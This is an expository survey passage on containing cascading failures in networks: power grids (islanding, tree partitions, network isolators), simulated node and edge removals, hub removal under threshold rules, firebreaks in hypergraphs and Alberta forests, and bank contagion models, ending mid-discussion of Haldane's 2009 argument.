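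When two lines share a loop, the failure of one nearly always changes the flow on the other, but symmetry can cancel this effect. If a3–a4 fails in the eight-node graph, nothing changes in B, because a1 and a2 are each connected equally well to a3 and a4. *Failure Localization in Power Systems via Tree Partitions* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2018) gives a similar example and shows that tiny random differences between the lines are enough to restore the effect. A test on a model with identical lines can therefore miss a route by which failures could spread in the real grid.

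### Islanding

The most drastic barrier is islanding, where operators open every alternating-current tie between areas. No loop can then cross the boundary, but each island must balance its own generation and load. *SPARC* (2026), a study of how substation failures affect internet facilities, notes that European separations have had opposite outcomes. The three islands formed in 2006 kept power after shedding load, while Italy in 2003 and the Iberian Peninsula in 2025 lost power after separating.

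Planners also have to consider which generators end up together. After a large disturbance, some groups of generators speed up and slow down in step, and engineers call these groups coherent. Generators from different coherent groups may lose synchronism if they share an island, and their protective equipment then disconnects them. *REGRID-QAOA* (2026) gives a typical formulation of the problem: create one island for each coherent group, keep each island connected, and minimise the total power on the cut lines.

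This is close to the minimum cut of the previous section, with each line weighted by its present flow. Minimising the total weight of the cut lines also limits the imbalance, since an island's shortage or surplus cannot be larger than the total flow on its severed lines.

In 2021, Bialek and Vahidinasab found little reported industry use of the many published islanding methods (*Tree-Partitioning as an Emergency Measure to Contain Cascading Line Failures*). They think the main reason is that islanding is so drastic. System operators try to keep a grid together, but islanding requires them to open many lines at once, shed load and later resynchronise the islands.

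### Tree partitions

A tree partition keeps the grid connected but divides it into clusters joined only by bridges, with no loops among the clusters. Guo and colleagues proved that, in the DC model, the failure of a line that is not a bridge does not change any flow outside its cluster.

Bialek and Vahidinasab give a short argument for this. Suppose an operator has opened a2–b2, so that a1–b1 is a bridge. Everything that A generates and does not use must leave over that bridge:

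f(a1–b1) = Σ p_i, over all nodes i in A

In the example this is 10. The sum does not depend on the lines inside A, so the bridge still carries 10 after a1–a2 fails. The flows in B therefore depend only on this fixed supply of 10 units at b1, B's own generation and consumption, and B's own lines.

With more clusters, an operator can work out the bridge flows by starting at the ends of the tree, without using any line's susceptance. Bialek and Vahidinasab did this for the IEEE 118-bus network, a standard test model, after dividing its buses (nodes) into five clusters. Cluster 2 had a surplus of 102 megawatts (MW), all of which had to cross its bridge to cluster 4. Cluster 4 needed 44 MW, so the other 58 MW went on to cluster 1. Cluster 1 needed 2 MW, so 56 MW went on to cluster 5, which got the remaining 53 MW it needed from cluster 3.

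The guarantee fails if a second tie is kept. With both ties closed, the total flow from A to B was also fixed at 10, but the failure of a1–a2 changed the split between the ties from 5 and 5 to 7 and 3, which changed the flows inside B. Bialek and Vahidinasab expect the shift to be small if the ends of the two ties are electrically close together, so two such ties may contain failures well enough in practice.

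A bridge has to carry the whole exchange by itself. In the earlier example, opening one tie made things worse, but the same cut creates a working tree partition if the remaining tie is rated at 10 or more. The lines inside the clusters also need spare capacity. Opening a2–b2 raises the flow on b1–b2 from 7 to 9.5 units because b2 now gets all its power through B.

Losing a bridge is also more serious than losing an ordinary line. It leaves one side with too much power and the other with too little, so both have to adjust their generation or load. Guo and colleagues proved that this normally changes the flow on every remaining line. The other flows stay the same if the bridge was carrying no power, as when a small local grid already meets its own demand.

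*Localization & Mitigation of Cascading Failures in Power Systems, Part II* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2020) extends the theorem to simultaneous line failures and to cascades with many steps. Simultaneous failures that do not disconnect the grid affect only the clusters in which they occur. A cascade that starts with one line inside a cluster can spread beyond it only if the failures split the grid into islands, which may happen if they cut off part of the cluster.

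### Choosing the lines to switch off

Most transmission grids have many loops and few useful bridges, so operators have to create a tree partition by opening lines. Lan and Zocca (2021), in *Mixed-integer linear programming approaches for tree partitioning of power networks*, put the choice into a general form. The planner starts with k groups of coherent generators and selects both the clusters and the lines to open, under three conditions:

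1. The network stays connected.
2. The k clusters form a tree, which means that exactly k − 1 ties stay in service.
3. Each coherent group of generators lies within one cluster.

The planner then minimises one of two quantities:

power-flow disruption = Σ |f_ij|, over the opened lines, using the flows before switching

network congestion = the largest |f_ij| / c_ij, over the remaining lines, using the flows after switching

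Here c_ij is the rating of a line. Disruption is a rough measure of the shock to the grid and suits an emergency. It is easy to minimise once the clusters are fixed, because the planner only has to find the tree of ties that carries the most power and open the rest. Congestion shows whether the new arrangement will overload a line, but the planner has to recalculate the flows for every combination of lines.

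In the eight-node graph, the disruption is 5 whichever tie the operator opens, but the remaining tie must then carry 10 units. If a1–b1 is rated for 10 units and a2–b2 for 6, opening a2–b2 loads a1–b1 exactly to its limit, while opening a1–b1 overloads a2–b2 by 4 units.

The two aims also conflicted in Bialek and Vahidinasab's test on the 118-bus network. They assumed that five lines that would carry more load after the switching were already at their limits. Of the seventeen ties between their five clusters, four had to stay in place.

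| Plan | Ties opened | Power on opened ties | Load shed to balance clusters | Overloads on the five lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islanding | 17 | 366 MW | 155 MW | Not reported |
| Tree with least disruption | 13 | 146 MW | 0 | 62 MW |
| Tree with least overload | 13 | 332 MW | 0 | 20 MW |

The last plan came from calculating the flows for all 420 possible trees. Either tree avoids the 155 MW of load shedding that islanding requires to balance supply and demand in each island, although the operator might still have to shed some load to relieve the overloads.

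Opening lines does not always cause much congestion. Guo and colleagues split the same test network into two regions of similar size by opening three lines. Flow rose on 47% of the remaining lines, but on nine in ten of those it rose by no more than 10%. This result does not contradict the overloads in the table, because they chose a different split and did not assume that particular lines were already full.

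Lan and Zocca tried both objectives on ten test networks with up to 2,848 nodes, divided into two to five clusters, which made 40 cases. In every network, the most heavily loaded line started exactly at its rating. In 26 cases, they found a partition that overloaded no line. In the other 14, the best partition they found left at least one line over its rating, by up to 58%. An operator would then have to change generation or shed load as well. In simulated cascades, tree partitions reduced the average loss of load, but not in every network.

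### Network isolators

Another way to protect B is to add ties. *Network isolators inhibit failure spreading in complex networks* (Kaiser, Latora and Witthaut, 2021) describes patterns of links that block the effect of a line failure as completely as a bridge does. The links between two parts of a network can be written as a matrix, with a row for each node in one part and a column for each node in the other. Each entry is the susceptance of the link between those nodes, or zero if there is none. If this matrix has rank 1, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row, a line failure inside one part changes no flow inside the other.

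In the eight-node graph, only the entries for a1, a2, b1 and b2 matter, because no other node has a tie. The last column of this table gives the change in flow on b1–b2 when a1–a2 fails while carrying 7 units.

| Ties between A and B | Row for a1 | Row for a2 | Rank | Change on b1–b2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1–b1 and a2–b2 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 2 | 1 unit |
| a1–b1 only | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a1–b1, a2–b2, a1–b2 and a2–b1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
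| a1–b1, a1–b2 and a2–b1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 2 | 0.54 units |

Removing one tie therefore protects the lines in B as well as adding two does. Under a contact rule, the two extra ties would only give the failure more paths into B.

To see why rank 1 is enough, note that it lets us write the susceptance of every tie as a product u_i v_j, with one factor for the node in A and one for the node in B. The power that flows from A into node j of B is then

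Σ_i u_i v_j (θ_i − θ_j) = v_j U (θ̄ − θ_j)

where U is the sum of the factors u_i and θ̄ is the average of the angles in A, weighted by those factors. The individual angles in A have dropped out, and only their average remains. The flows inside B are the same as if all its imports came from one imaginary node with angle θ̄. The total import is fixed by A's surplus, just as it was with a bridge. If a failure changes θ̄, all the angles in B move by the same amount, and the differences between them, which determine the flows, stay the same.

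A real node can play the same role. If two areas share only one node, line failures in one do not change the flows in the other. An isolator has this effect without sending all the power through a single substation.

With all four ties in place, the failure of a1–a2 raises a1's angle by 1.75 and lowers a2's by the same amount, so their average stays the same. *Topological theory of resilience and failure spreading in flow networks* (2020) explains this by the fact that the routes that would push power one way through a line in B exactly cancel those that would push it the other way. Kaiser and colleagues note that this effect does not occur in models that route everything along shortest paths, such as Motter and Lai's.

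The ties themselves have no such protection. In the example, half of the lost line's 7 units now travel from a1 to b1 or b2 and straight back to a2. This changes the flow on each of a1's two ties by 1.75 units towards B, and on each of a2's by 1.75 units towards A. The rerouted flow uses no line inside B, but it could still overload a tie.

An isolator also needs the right susceptances. With four ties, the products of the two opposite pairs have to match:

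b(a1–b1) · b(a2–b2) = b(a1–b2) · b(a2–b1)

Small errors in the link strengths make an isolator leak a little. Kaiser and colleagues varied the strengths at random and found that the flow changes on the protected side grew gradually as the matrix moved away from rank 1. Losing a whole tie is a larger error. Without a2–b2, the isolator lets through about half as much as the original two ties did (last row of the table), but B stays connected to A, whereas losing a bridge would disconnect them.

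Kaiser and colleagues also designed an isolator for a 269-node model of the Scandinavian grid. They split two Norwegian substations into two nodes each and joined the new nodes with four links, including a new overhead line. In the original model, losing one line in western Norway caused a cascade that broke up the grid. With the isolator, the cascade did not spread to the rest of the grid. The design keeps the areas connected, but the grid owner has to build it in advance, whereas a control room can open existing lines during an emergency.

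In the eight-node graph, the three barriers compare as follows:

| Barrier | Change to the two ties | Power A can still send to B | What it blocks | What still crosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islanding | Remove both | None | All changes in flow, and the effects of lost generation | Common causes and faults in shared control systems |
| Tree partition | Remove one | 10 units, if the other tie can carry them | Flow changes from line failures inside a group | Effects of lost generation or of losing the bridge |
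| Network isolator | Remove none and add two | 10 units, if the four ties can carry their shares | Flow changes on lines inside the other group | Flow changes on the ties, and effects of lost generation |

### Alternating current

The theorems about bridges and isolators hold exactly in the linear model. Real power flow also involves losses, changing voltages and the sine of the angle differences. Lan and Zocca point out that nobody has a formal proof for tree partitions under the full AC equations, so the evidence for that case comes from simulations.

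That support is fairly good for single failures. *Line Failure Localization of Power Networks Part II* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2020) compared the two models on a version of the 118-bus network divided into blocks. Under AC flow, failures had small effects in other blocks instead of none. For four of the lines, however, the AC equations did not converge after the failure, so those cases provide no evidence of containment. Kaiser and colleagues added an isolator to a model of the British grid, which reduced the flow changes on the protected side about a hundredfold under full AC flow.

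The linear approximation does much worse when an operator opens many lines at once. To save time, Bialek and Vahidinasab tried to pick a tree using the linear model's factors for how a lost line's flow spreads over the others. For the tree that looked best, the linear model predicted 11 MW of overloads, but a full AC calculation gave 165 MW. Operators would therefore need to check a planned partition with an AC calculation before using it, even if the linear theory is a good guide to how failures spread afterwards.

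### Lost generation and voltage

The theorems also assume that generation and consumption stay fixed in every cluster. Line failures often cause generators to disconnect, which immediately changes the flow on a bridge. Suppose a generator in A trips and A's surplus falls from 10 units to 4. Whether a bridge or an isolator joins A to B, B receives 6 fewer units unless generators in A make up the difference. The frequency falls across the connected grid, and generators everywhere in it respond.

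Whether staying connected is better than islanding depends on how much power is missing. If the shortfall is smaller than the whole grid's reserves, the clusters can cover it together without shedding load, which an island might not have managed alone. If it is larger, the frequency may keep falling and force operators to shed load in every cluster, whereas islanding would have limited the damage to one area.

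The proofs also do not cover voltage problems, because the DC model treats voltages as fixed. Bialek and Vahidinasab argue that a line failure lowers voltages mostly nearby, so clusters with weak connections between them would contain much of the effect. That is a judgement about ordinary voltage drops, and it does not rule out a runaway rise or collapse that crosses a bridge. Replacing the ties with high-voltage direct-current lines would let operators control the flow, but Guo and colleagues warn that such lines are sensitive to voltage disturbances, so trouble in one area could trip them and set off failures in another.

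Bialek and Vahidinasab suggest combining two of the barriers. Operators would first form a tree partition, which keeps power moving between the clusters, and open the bridges only if frequency, voltage or loss of synchronism threatened the whole grid. They did not test this plan. Their slowest calculation for the 118-bus network took about nine seconds on a laptop, but they did not settle how an operator would know when to take either step.

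## Simulated cascades: when removals help and when they backfire

In simulations, shutting down lightly used nodes has kept ten times as many nodes connected, while removing the best-connected nodes has made cascades more than twenty times larger. The outcome depends on the spreading rule, when nodes are removed, and what the researcher counts as damage.

### Shutting down nodes to relieve the rest

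*Cascade control and defense in complex networks* (Motter, 2004) made the proposal that *Physics Today* compared to foresters' firebreaks. Its simulated cascades spread by Motter and Lai's load-shift rule, in which every node sends one unit to every other node along the shortest path. The networks had 5,000 nodes, a few of them hubs with many links, and each node could carry 1.5 times its starting load. The cascade began when the five most heavily loaded nodes (0.1%) failed.

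In Motter's simulations, the largest group of nodes still connected after a cascade held about 6% of the network when there was no intervention. Shutting down a suitable share of the lightly loaded nodes after the first failures, but before any overloads, raised this to about 60%.

This works because each node both creates load and carries load for others. The load that node i creates is

Σ_j (D_ij + 1), over all other nodes j

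where D_ij is the number of edges on the shortest path from i to j. A node on the fringe of the network sends its units a long way, and few paths between other nodes run through it. It therefore creates more load than it carries, and shutting it down relieves the others.

In the eight-node graph, a3 creates 20 units of load and carries 14, counting the units it sends and receives. Node a1 creates 17 and carries 23. Suppose every node can carry 20% more than its normal load, which gives a1, a2, b1 and b2 a limit of 27.6 each. If a1 fails, all traffic between the groups has to use the a2–b2 link. The loads on a2 and b2 rise to 28 and 30, so both fail, and the groups lose contact. If a3 shuts down before a2 and b2 fail, their loads are only 18 and 22, and both survive.

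| Response to the failure of a1 | Nodes still working | Largest connected group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 |
| Shut down a3 | 6 | 6 |
| Shut down a3 and a4 | 5 | 5 |
| Cut a2–b2 | 7 | 4 |

One shutdown is enough here, and a second only adds to the losses. Motter found the same pattern in the large networks. If too few nodes shut down, the cascade still causes most of the losses. If more than about 40% shut down, the cascade hardly spreads, but the shutdowns themselves cause nearly all the losses. Total losses are lowest between these extremes.

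Four ways of choosing the nodes gave almost identical results: the lowest load, the fewest links, the longest average distance to other nodes, and the largest excess of created over carried load. The four measures nearly coincide in these networks. All four were calculated from the network as it was before the first failure, so an operator could prepare the list of nodes in advance.

Motter calls the strategy costless because it adds nothing to the network, but users of the nodes that shut down lose service. Suppose that the shutdown means losing 40% of the network whether or not a cascade would have followed, and that an unchecked cascade means losing 94%. The shutdown is then worthwhile only if the chance of such a cascade is above about 43%. The chance may well be that high when the five busiest nodes have just failed, but most first failures are less serious.

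### Removing edges instead

Shutting down nodes works largely by reducing demand, so it resembles load shedding more than a firebreak. Motter also tested a defence that removes only edges. A node's load can exceed 1.5 times its starting value only if the load on at least one of its edges does too. Such edges are natural candidates for removal, but cutting one can overload another part of the network.

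Motter's method removes every edge that carries more than three times its starting load, recalculates the loads, and repeats until no such edge remains. The simulation lets overloaded nodes fail only after this. The share of the network still connected at the end rose about sixfold, to roughly a third. A lower limit would suppress the cascade better but break the network into more pieces. Motter did not look for the best limit, so the sixfold rise is not an upper bound on what edge removal could achieve.

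Removing a single link is sometimes enough to stop a cascade. Witthaut and Timme (2015), in *Nonlocal effects and countermeasures in cascading failures*, used the same routing rule on a map of the British transmission grid, but let overloaded lines fail instead of overloaded nodes. With a spare margin of 50%, the loss of one line overloaded three others, three, five and seven steps away, and the resulting cascade split the grid. Switching off a second line two steps from the first, at the moment the first failed, prevented the cascade and left the whole grid connected.

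The second line had been making the grid more fragile. Witthaut and Timme relate this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes traffic worse because drivers change their routes. In other cases, the best removal cut off a small part of the network, which reduced traffic in the rest. In simulations on artificial networks of 500 nodes with moderate spare capacity, the best single removal more than halved the number of disconnected nodes.

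The best place to cut depended on the margin. When it was small, overloads appeared far from the first failure, and the best edge to remove was about as far away as an edge picked at random. When it was large, both the overloads and the best edge were usually close by. Short detours also kept overloads local. If the failed line was one side of a triangle, the nearest overload was almost always on one of the other two sides. In a heavily loaded grid, where cuts are most needed, operators who look only at the area around a fault could therefore miss the most useful one.

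These results are for removing the best edge for each failure, chosen by its effect on the final outcome. An operator would have to identify that edge before the next line tripped, and the simulations do not test how well a quick guess would do.

### Barriers in power-flow simulations

The other grid simulations use the DC power-flow model and test standing barriers.

Lan and Zocca tested tree partitions by removing each line of a grid in turn. After each removal, their simulation balanced supply and demand in every connected part by cutting all loads there by the same proportion or by reducing generation. It then recalculated the flows and removed overloaded lines until no line was overloaded or no load was left. They did this for seven test grids of 39 to 793 nodes, using partitions into two, three and four clusters.

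The original networks lost 21.1% of their load on average across the seven grids. Partitions chosen to disrupt power flow least reduced this to 14.3%, and those chosen to minimise congestion reduced it to 15.9%. The best case was a 300-node grid, where the loss fell from 35% to 10%. Two other grids improved a lot. In three more, one type of partition did slightly better than the original network and the other did worse. A 500-node grid lost slightly more load with either type of partition.

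In some grids, the harm from having fewer lines and depending on bridges could outweigh the benefit of containment, but Lan and Zocca do not say what happened in the grids that got worse.

The test probably makes tree partitions look better than they would in general, for two reasons. First, Lan and Zocca left out three grids. Two had little to gain because they lost no more than 1% of their load on average even without a partition, and the third had no workable generation plan once it was split into four clusters. Second, Lan and Zocca recalculated the cheapest workable generation plan after each partition, before starting the cascades. A control room that opened the same lines in an emergency would start with generators still set for the old network, and perhaps with some lines already overloaded.

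The Scandinavian simulation by Kaiser and colleagues, in which an isolator contained the cascade from western Norway, also began from a prepared state, with every line at or below 80% of its rating. The simulation stopped as soon as the grid split into disconnected parts, so we cannot tell from it how much load the isolator saved.

Kaiser and colleagues also joined pairs of random networks through a fifth of their nodes and varied how many of the possible ties between those nodes were present. A line failure in one network had little effect on the other when either few or nearly all of the ties were present. Removing ties from a densely joined pair can therefore let more of the disturbance through at first, before further removals reduce it. Models with shortest-path routing, such as Motter and Lai's, lack this effect, so a researcher who used one to test an isolator could wrongly conclude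 that it does not work.

### The same removal under three rules

In the eight-node graph, shutting down a3 after a1 fails helps only if load shifts:

| Spreading rule | Nodes still working, no response | Nodes still working, a3 shut down |
|---|---|---|
| Contact, certain transmission | 0 | 0 |
| Threshold, one half | 7 | 4 |
| Load shift, 20% margin | 5 | 6 |

Under the contact rule, the failure reaches everyone through other edges. Under the threshold rule, a1's failure would not have spread if a3 had been left running. Shutting down a3 leaves a4 with only two neighbours, a1 and a2. Because a1 has failed, half of a4's neighbours have failed, so a4 fails too. Two of a2's three remaining neighbours have then failed, so a2 also fails.

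Cachero (2026), in *Compounding Vulnerability*, found the same kind of harm in much larger networks. Each network had 2,000 nodes, an average of four links per node, and a few large hubs. A node failed once at least 22% of its neighbours had failed. A cascade that began at one random node reached 0.86% of the network on average. After Cachero removed the 10% of nodes with the most links, the average rose to 23.1%.

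That average combines two very different outcomes. Before the removal, none of 1,000 simulated cascades reached more than a tenth of the network. Afterwards, 377 did, while most of the others stayed below 1%. The large cascades must therefore have reached around 60% of the network on average.

The reason is that, at a threshold of 22%, a node with four neighbours or fewer fails when one of them fails, while a node with five or more needs at least two failed neighbours. Hubs therefore stop most cascades. Removing them takes away that protection and makes the remaining nodes more fragile, because about 42% of those nodes' links led to a hub. A node that had six neighbours may have only three or four left, so one failed neighbour is enough to make it fail.

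Cachero estimated that each early failure caused an average of 0.85 further failures before the removal and about 1.2 after it. Cascades usually die out when this number is below 1 and can grow large when it is above 1.

In another test, Cachero kept the hubs but let each fail as soon as one neighbour failed. The average cascade then reached 96.5% of the network, compared with 18.7% when the hubs were removed and 0.28% in the original network. (This test used fewer runs, so the last two figures differ slightly from the earlier ones.) Removing a hub therefore helps by cutting paths along which failure can spread, but in this case it did more harm by also removing a barrier. Making the original hubs sturdier hardly changed the result, because they already stopped nearly all cascades.

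Removing the hubs made cascades larger only at thresholds from about 20% to 26%. At a threshold of 10%, most nodes were so fragile that the loss of paths mattered more, and removing the hubs reduced the average cascade from 90.0% to 42.6%. Above 26%, cascades stayed below 0.5% with or without hubs. Networks without large hubs showed no such jump, and Cachero expects none in power grids, where nodes have similar numbers of links. In five real networks, including an email network and a file-sharing network, removing the hubs raised the largest average cascade from less than 0.1% to between about 1% and 6%.

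Hub removal has the opposite effect on contact spread. Cachero also calculated what share of the edges must stay in place for a large part of the network to remain connected. Removing the hubs raised this share from 17% to 78%, which Cachero counts as a loss of robustness. But if each edge has a single, independent chance to pass on a failure, the same figure is the minimum transmission probability for a large outbreak, so removing the hubs gives strong protection against this kind of spread. A regulator who breaks up the best-connected institutions could therefore make contact spread much harder to start while making another kind of cascade much easier to start.

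### Choosing links when failures spread by contact

Under a contact rule, removing links cannot make a cascade larger, so the question is how much better a careful choice is than a random one. In *Targeted Disruption of Hypernetworks via Spectral Partitioning*, Bailey, Hasenjager and Fefferman (2026) tested this on hypergraphs, networks in which one link can connect a whole group of nodes, such as the members of a meeting. In each step, a group with at least one infected member had a 50% chance of infecting each uninfected member.

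Their method divided the groups into two clusters according to how much their memberships overlapped, and removed groups on the boundary between the clusters. This is much like placing a firebreak between two communities. They compared it with removing the same number of groups at random:

| Type of starting network | Fall in final infections, boundary groups removed | Fall in final infections, random groups removed |
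|---|---|---|
| Links placed at random | 18.6% | 1.1% |
| Mostly local links with a few shortcuts | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| A few large hubs | 3.1% | 7.8% |

The careful choice was clearly better on one network, but random removal was slightly better on another and more than twice as good on the third. Bailey and colleagues suggest that in the network with hubs, spread depends more on the hubs than on the boundaries between clusters. Where the outbreak started probably mattered too. Each simulation began with 10% of the nodes infected, chosen at random across the network, so a firebreak between clusters had no uninfected side to protect.

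The three rows are not comparable because the share of boundary groups removed ranged from 10% in the network with hubs to 50% in the random network. Bailey and colleagues also used only one network of each type, so the small difference in the second row could easily reverse on another network. The result therefore does not support random removal as a general policy.

Carefully chosen firebreaks did better in a study by Yemshanov, Liu and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating fuelbreak strategies for compartmentalizing a fire-prone forest landscape in Alberta, Canada*. They divided the forest into 834 hexagonal cells of 400 hectares each and simulated 60,000 fire seasons with random ignitions and weather. They then recorded every pair of cells where a fire starting in the first could reach the second. An optimisation program chose which borders between neighbouring cells to turn into firebreaks,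 so that as few of these pairs as possible stayed connected.

They compared this with treating the cells most likely to burn, at what they judged to be an equal cost:

| Budget, in border segments | Pairs still connected, borders chosen to block routes | Pairs still connected, likeliest cells treated |
|---|---|---|
| 62 | 84.6% | 95.2% |
| 125 | 71.1% | 91.7% |
| 200 | 58.1% | 86.1% |

The cells most likely to burn were mostly clustered, and fires could go around them. The chosen borders formed long lines, roughly perpendicular to the prevailing wind. Each additional segment helped less than the ones before it.

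The choice of goal mattered less than the choice between routes and hotspots. With 200 segments, the plan in the table reduced the largest area that one fire could reach from 83 cells to 51. A plan designed to shrink that area reduced it to 37 cells and still left only 59.3% of the pairs connected. But when Yemshanov and colleagues weighted each pair by how often fire spread between its cells, the plan in the table left 73.0% of the original risk, because most fires were small and never reached a firebreak.

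Unlike the boundary method for hypergraphs, this method used information about how fires spread, including their direction. It also dealt with single ignitions, which leave most of the forest unburnt and worth protecting.

### Timing and the measure of damage

In the eight-node example, a3 has to shut down before a2 and b2 fail. One step later, the two groups are already disconnected from each other, and shutting down a3 only adds to the damage. Motter assumes that every removal happens after the first failures and before the first overloads. The simulations leave out the time needed to detect a fault, choose what to remove and remove it, so they give an upper limit on what an operator with the same plan could achieve.

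The measure of damage can also change which response looks best. After a1 fails, cutting a2–b2 keeps seven nodes working in two separate groups, while shutting down a3 keeps six working in one group. Motter measures success by the size of the largest connected group, so shutting down a3 scores better. This measure treats every separation as a loss, which biases it against firebreaks that work by splitting the network. A power company whose two areas could each supply themselves might prefer to cut a2–b2.

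Studies also differ in whether they count the removal itself as damage. Motter counts the removed nodes as lost. Cachero's cascade sizes leave out the deleted hubs, so the harm is in addition to the loss of a tenth of the nodes. Yemshanov and colleagues count connected pairs of cells and leave out the forest cleared to make the breaks. These differences make it impossible to rank the methods by their headline percentages.

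### Failures outside the model

A simulation can test a firebreak only against the routes of spread its author included. In the Alberta study's model, fire never crosses a firebreak. Yemshanov and colleagues chose a width of 2.15 kilometres to stop most embers, but warn that extreme weather may still carry fire across. The longest ember flights recorded in southeastern Australia covered more than six times that distance.

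Simulating 60,000 fire seasons on the same map makes the estimated chance of each modelled route more precise, but it cannot reveal a route that the model leaves out.

Simulations also cannot show how often the conditions for a good or bad result occur in practice. Cachero's result requires thresholds within a range of about six percentage points, and the power-flow results depend on how heavily loaded the lines are when the first one fails. Knowing whether a real network is in the harmful range requires measuring the limits at which its nodes fail, and those limits may change during a crisis.

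## Models of bank contagion and what they say about separation

A bank's equity is the value of its assets minus its debts, and the bank fails when its losses exceed that equity. The threshold for failure is therefore an amount of money rather than a number of failed neighbours. An exposure is the amount one bank loses if another cannot pay. Exposures can spread losses from a failed borrower to its lenders, but they can also prevent failures, because several lenders sharing a loss may survive it when one lender alone would not. Separating banks therefore protects them against some losses and makes others more dangerous.

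### How banks settle debts they cannot pay

When banks owe one another money, the amount each can pay depends on what it receives from the rest. Caccioli, Barucca and Kobayashi (2017), in *Network models of financial systemic risk*, describe the standard way to work out who gets what, a clearing rule by Eisenberg and Noe. A bank pays in full if it can. If it can't, it pays out everything it has, and each creditor gets a share in proportion to its claim:

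payment by bank i = min(total debt of i, outside funds of i + payments i receives from other banks)

The calculation starts with every bank paying in full. It then reduces the payments of the banks that cannot do so, and repeats this step until the payments stop changing. Under mild conditions, only one set of payments fits the rule.

*Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) adds outside creditors, such as depositors, employees and the tax authorities, whom each bank must pay before it pays other banks.

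### Four banks and two losses

Suppose four banks each have equity of 4, owe other banks 30 in total and have lent other banks 30. Bank 1 loses 10 on its own investments. Its equity absorbs 4, and its creditors lose the other 6. If it owes 10 to each of the other three banks, each loses 2 and none fails. If it owes all 30 to bank 2, that bank loses 6 and fails.

Now suppose bank 1 loses 22, so 18 passes on. With three equal creditors, each loses 6 and fails. If the banks instead form two separate pairs, each lending only to its partner, bank 2 fails but banks 3 and 4 lose nothing.

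The clearing rule gives these final results:

| Interbank debts | Failures if bank 1 loses 10 | Failures if bank 1 loses 22 | Outside creditors' loss (10 / 22) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each bank owes the other three equally | 1 | 4 | 0 / 6 |
| Ring: each bank owes only the next | 2 | 4 | 0 / 6 |
| Two separate pairs | 2 | 2 | 2 / 14 |
| None | 1 | 1 | 6 / 18 |

The last column shows who bears the loss under separation. In the paired network, banks 1 and 2 cannot fully repay each other, so their payments to each other shrink until bank 1 pays bank 2 nothing. Their combined equity absorbs 8 of the 22 lost, and bank 1's outside creditors lose the other 14. The separation protects banks 3 and 4 by leaving more of the loss with bank 1's depositors and other outside creditors.

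The turning point is a loss of 16, the total equity of the four banks. Acemoglu and colleagues prove this for any number of banks with equal total debts and claims, as long as those debts are large enough. For smaller losses, sharing debts equally among all banks is the safest arrangement and the ring is the most fragile. For larger losses, these two are equally bad, and networks with weakly linked groups do better.

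The groups do not have to be completely separate. Suppose each bank owes 27 to its partner and 3 to one bank in the other pair. Even if banks 1 and 2 pay nothing, banks 3 and 4 lose only 3 each and survive. Under a contact rule where failure always spreads across a tie, one remaining tie would be enough to spread it to the other pair, but here a bank cannot lose more than it has lent.

For networks in which any two banks owe each other the same amount, Acemoglu and colleagues connect the size of the cascade to a quantity much like a minimum cut. They consider every way to divide the banks into two groups, S and T, and take the smallest value of

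φ = (debts of T's members to S's members ÷ one bank's total interbank debt) ÷ (size of S × size of T)

Dividing by the group sizes favours cuts between groups of similar size. In the four-bank example, φ is 1/3 when all the banks share equally, 0.05 with the weak ties and 0 with separate pairs. For losses above the turning point, they prove that every bank fails if φ is above one limit, and that at least one survives if φ is below a lower limit.

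### Which losses to prepare for

The choice between equal sharing and pairs depends on how likely a large loss is. Suppose bank 1 loses either 10 or 22, with probability q for the larger loss. Equal sharing leads to 1 + 3q failures on average, and pairs always lead to 2, so pairs are better only if q is above one third. *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2020), a survey, reports the same dependence in more general models. A fully connected network has the fewest expected failures if most losses are small, and a network with no links does best if large losses are likely. For other mixtures of losses, a network between these extremes can do best.

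The number of losses matters too. If two of the four banks lose 10 each, the total of 20 exceeds the four banks' joint equity, and equal sharing brings them all down. Splitting the banks into pairs saves two of them if both losses hit the same pair, but none if one loss hits each pair. Compartments therefore help only when the losses are concentrated.

Rules that limit exposures can have mixed effects for the same reason. The US Dodd-Frank Act limits a large financial firm's exposure to any single counterparty. If the four banks still want to lend 30 each and the limit is 10, each must lend 10 to each of the other three. This protects them when one bank loses 10, but all four fail when it loses 22. A limit low enough to reduce total lending would work differently, since Acemoglu and colleagues prove that raising all interbank debts by the same factor makes the network less stable, whatever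 its structure.

### Fewer partners or less lending

What a bank does with the money after it drops a borrower can decide whether the cut helps. In a model by Gai and Kapadia (2010), each bank divides its interbank lending equally among its borrowers and recovers nothing from those that fail. As Caccioli and colleagues show, this is Watts's threshold model with one-way edges. A bank fails when

share of its borrowers that have failed > its equity ÷ its total interbank lending

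Cutting an exposure does the most good when total lending falls with it. A bank with equity of 4 that lends 18 to five borrowers, 3.6 to each, survives the default of any one of them. If it drops one borrower and lends the same 18 to the other four, each loan grows to 4.5, and a single default destroys the bank. If it keeps the 3.6 in cash instead, it still survives any single default, and one fewer borrower can default on it.

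Gai and Kapadia describe such networks as "robust yet fragile" because contagion is rare but can bring down most of the system when it happens. *Sensitivity and Computational Complexity in Financial Networks* (2015) notes that in their model the damage from a single large shock depends heavily on where it hits. Acemoglu and colleagues use the same phrase for a different pattern, in which a network resists losses up to a certain size and fails under larger ones.

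*Financial Networks and Contagion* (Elliott, Golub and Jackson, 2014) separates the number of a firm's partners from the total size of its stakes in them. In the model, firms own shares in one another, so when bankruptcy costs reduce the value of a failed firm, its owners lose value too. As in Watts's model, a moderate number of partners is the most dangerous. Here, diversification protects firms with many partners, because each owns too little of any other for one failure to bring it down.

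Larger total stakes also make a firm depend more on its partners and less on its own investments. Losses on its own investments are then less likely to start a cascade, but its partners' losses are more likely to reach it.

### Haldane's case for restructuring

Seven months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, Haldane (2009) argued in *Rethinking the financial network* that regulators should redesign the network as well as supervise individual banks. Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, used Herbert Simon's parable of two watchmakers whose watches each have 1,000 parts. One builds each watch in a single run and has to start again after every interruption, while the other builds sub-assemblies of ten pieces and loses only the one in progress. With a 1% chance of interruption at each step, the first finishes 44 watches per million attempts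 and the second finishes about nine in ten.

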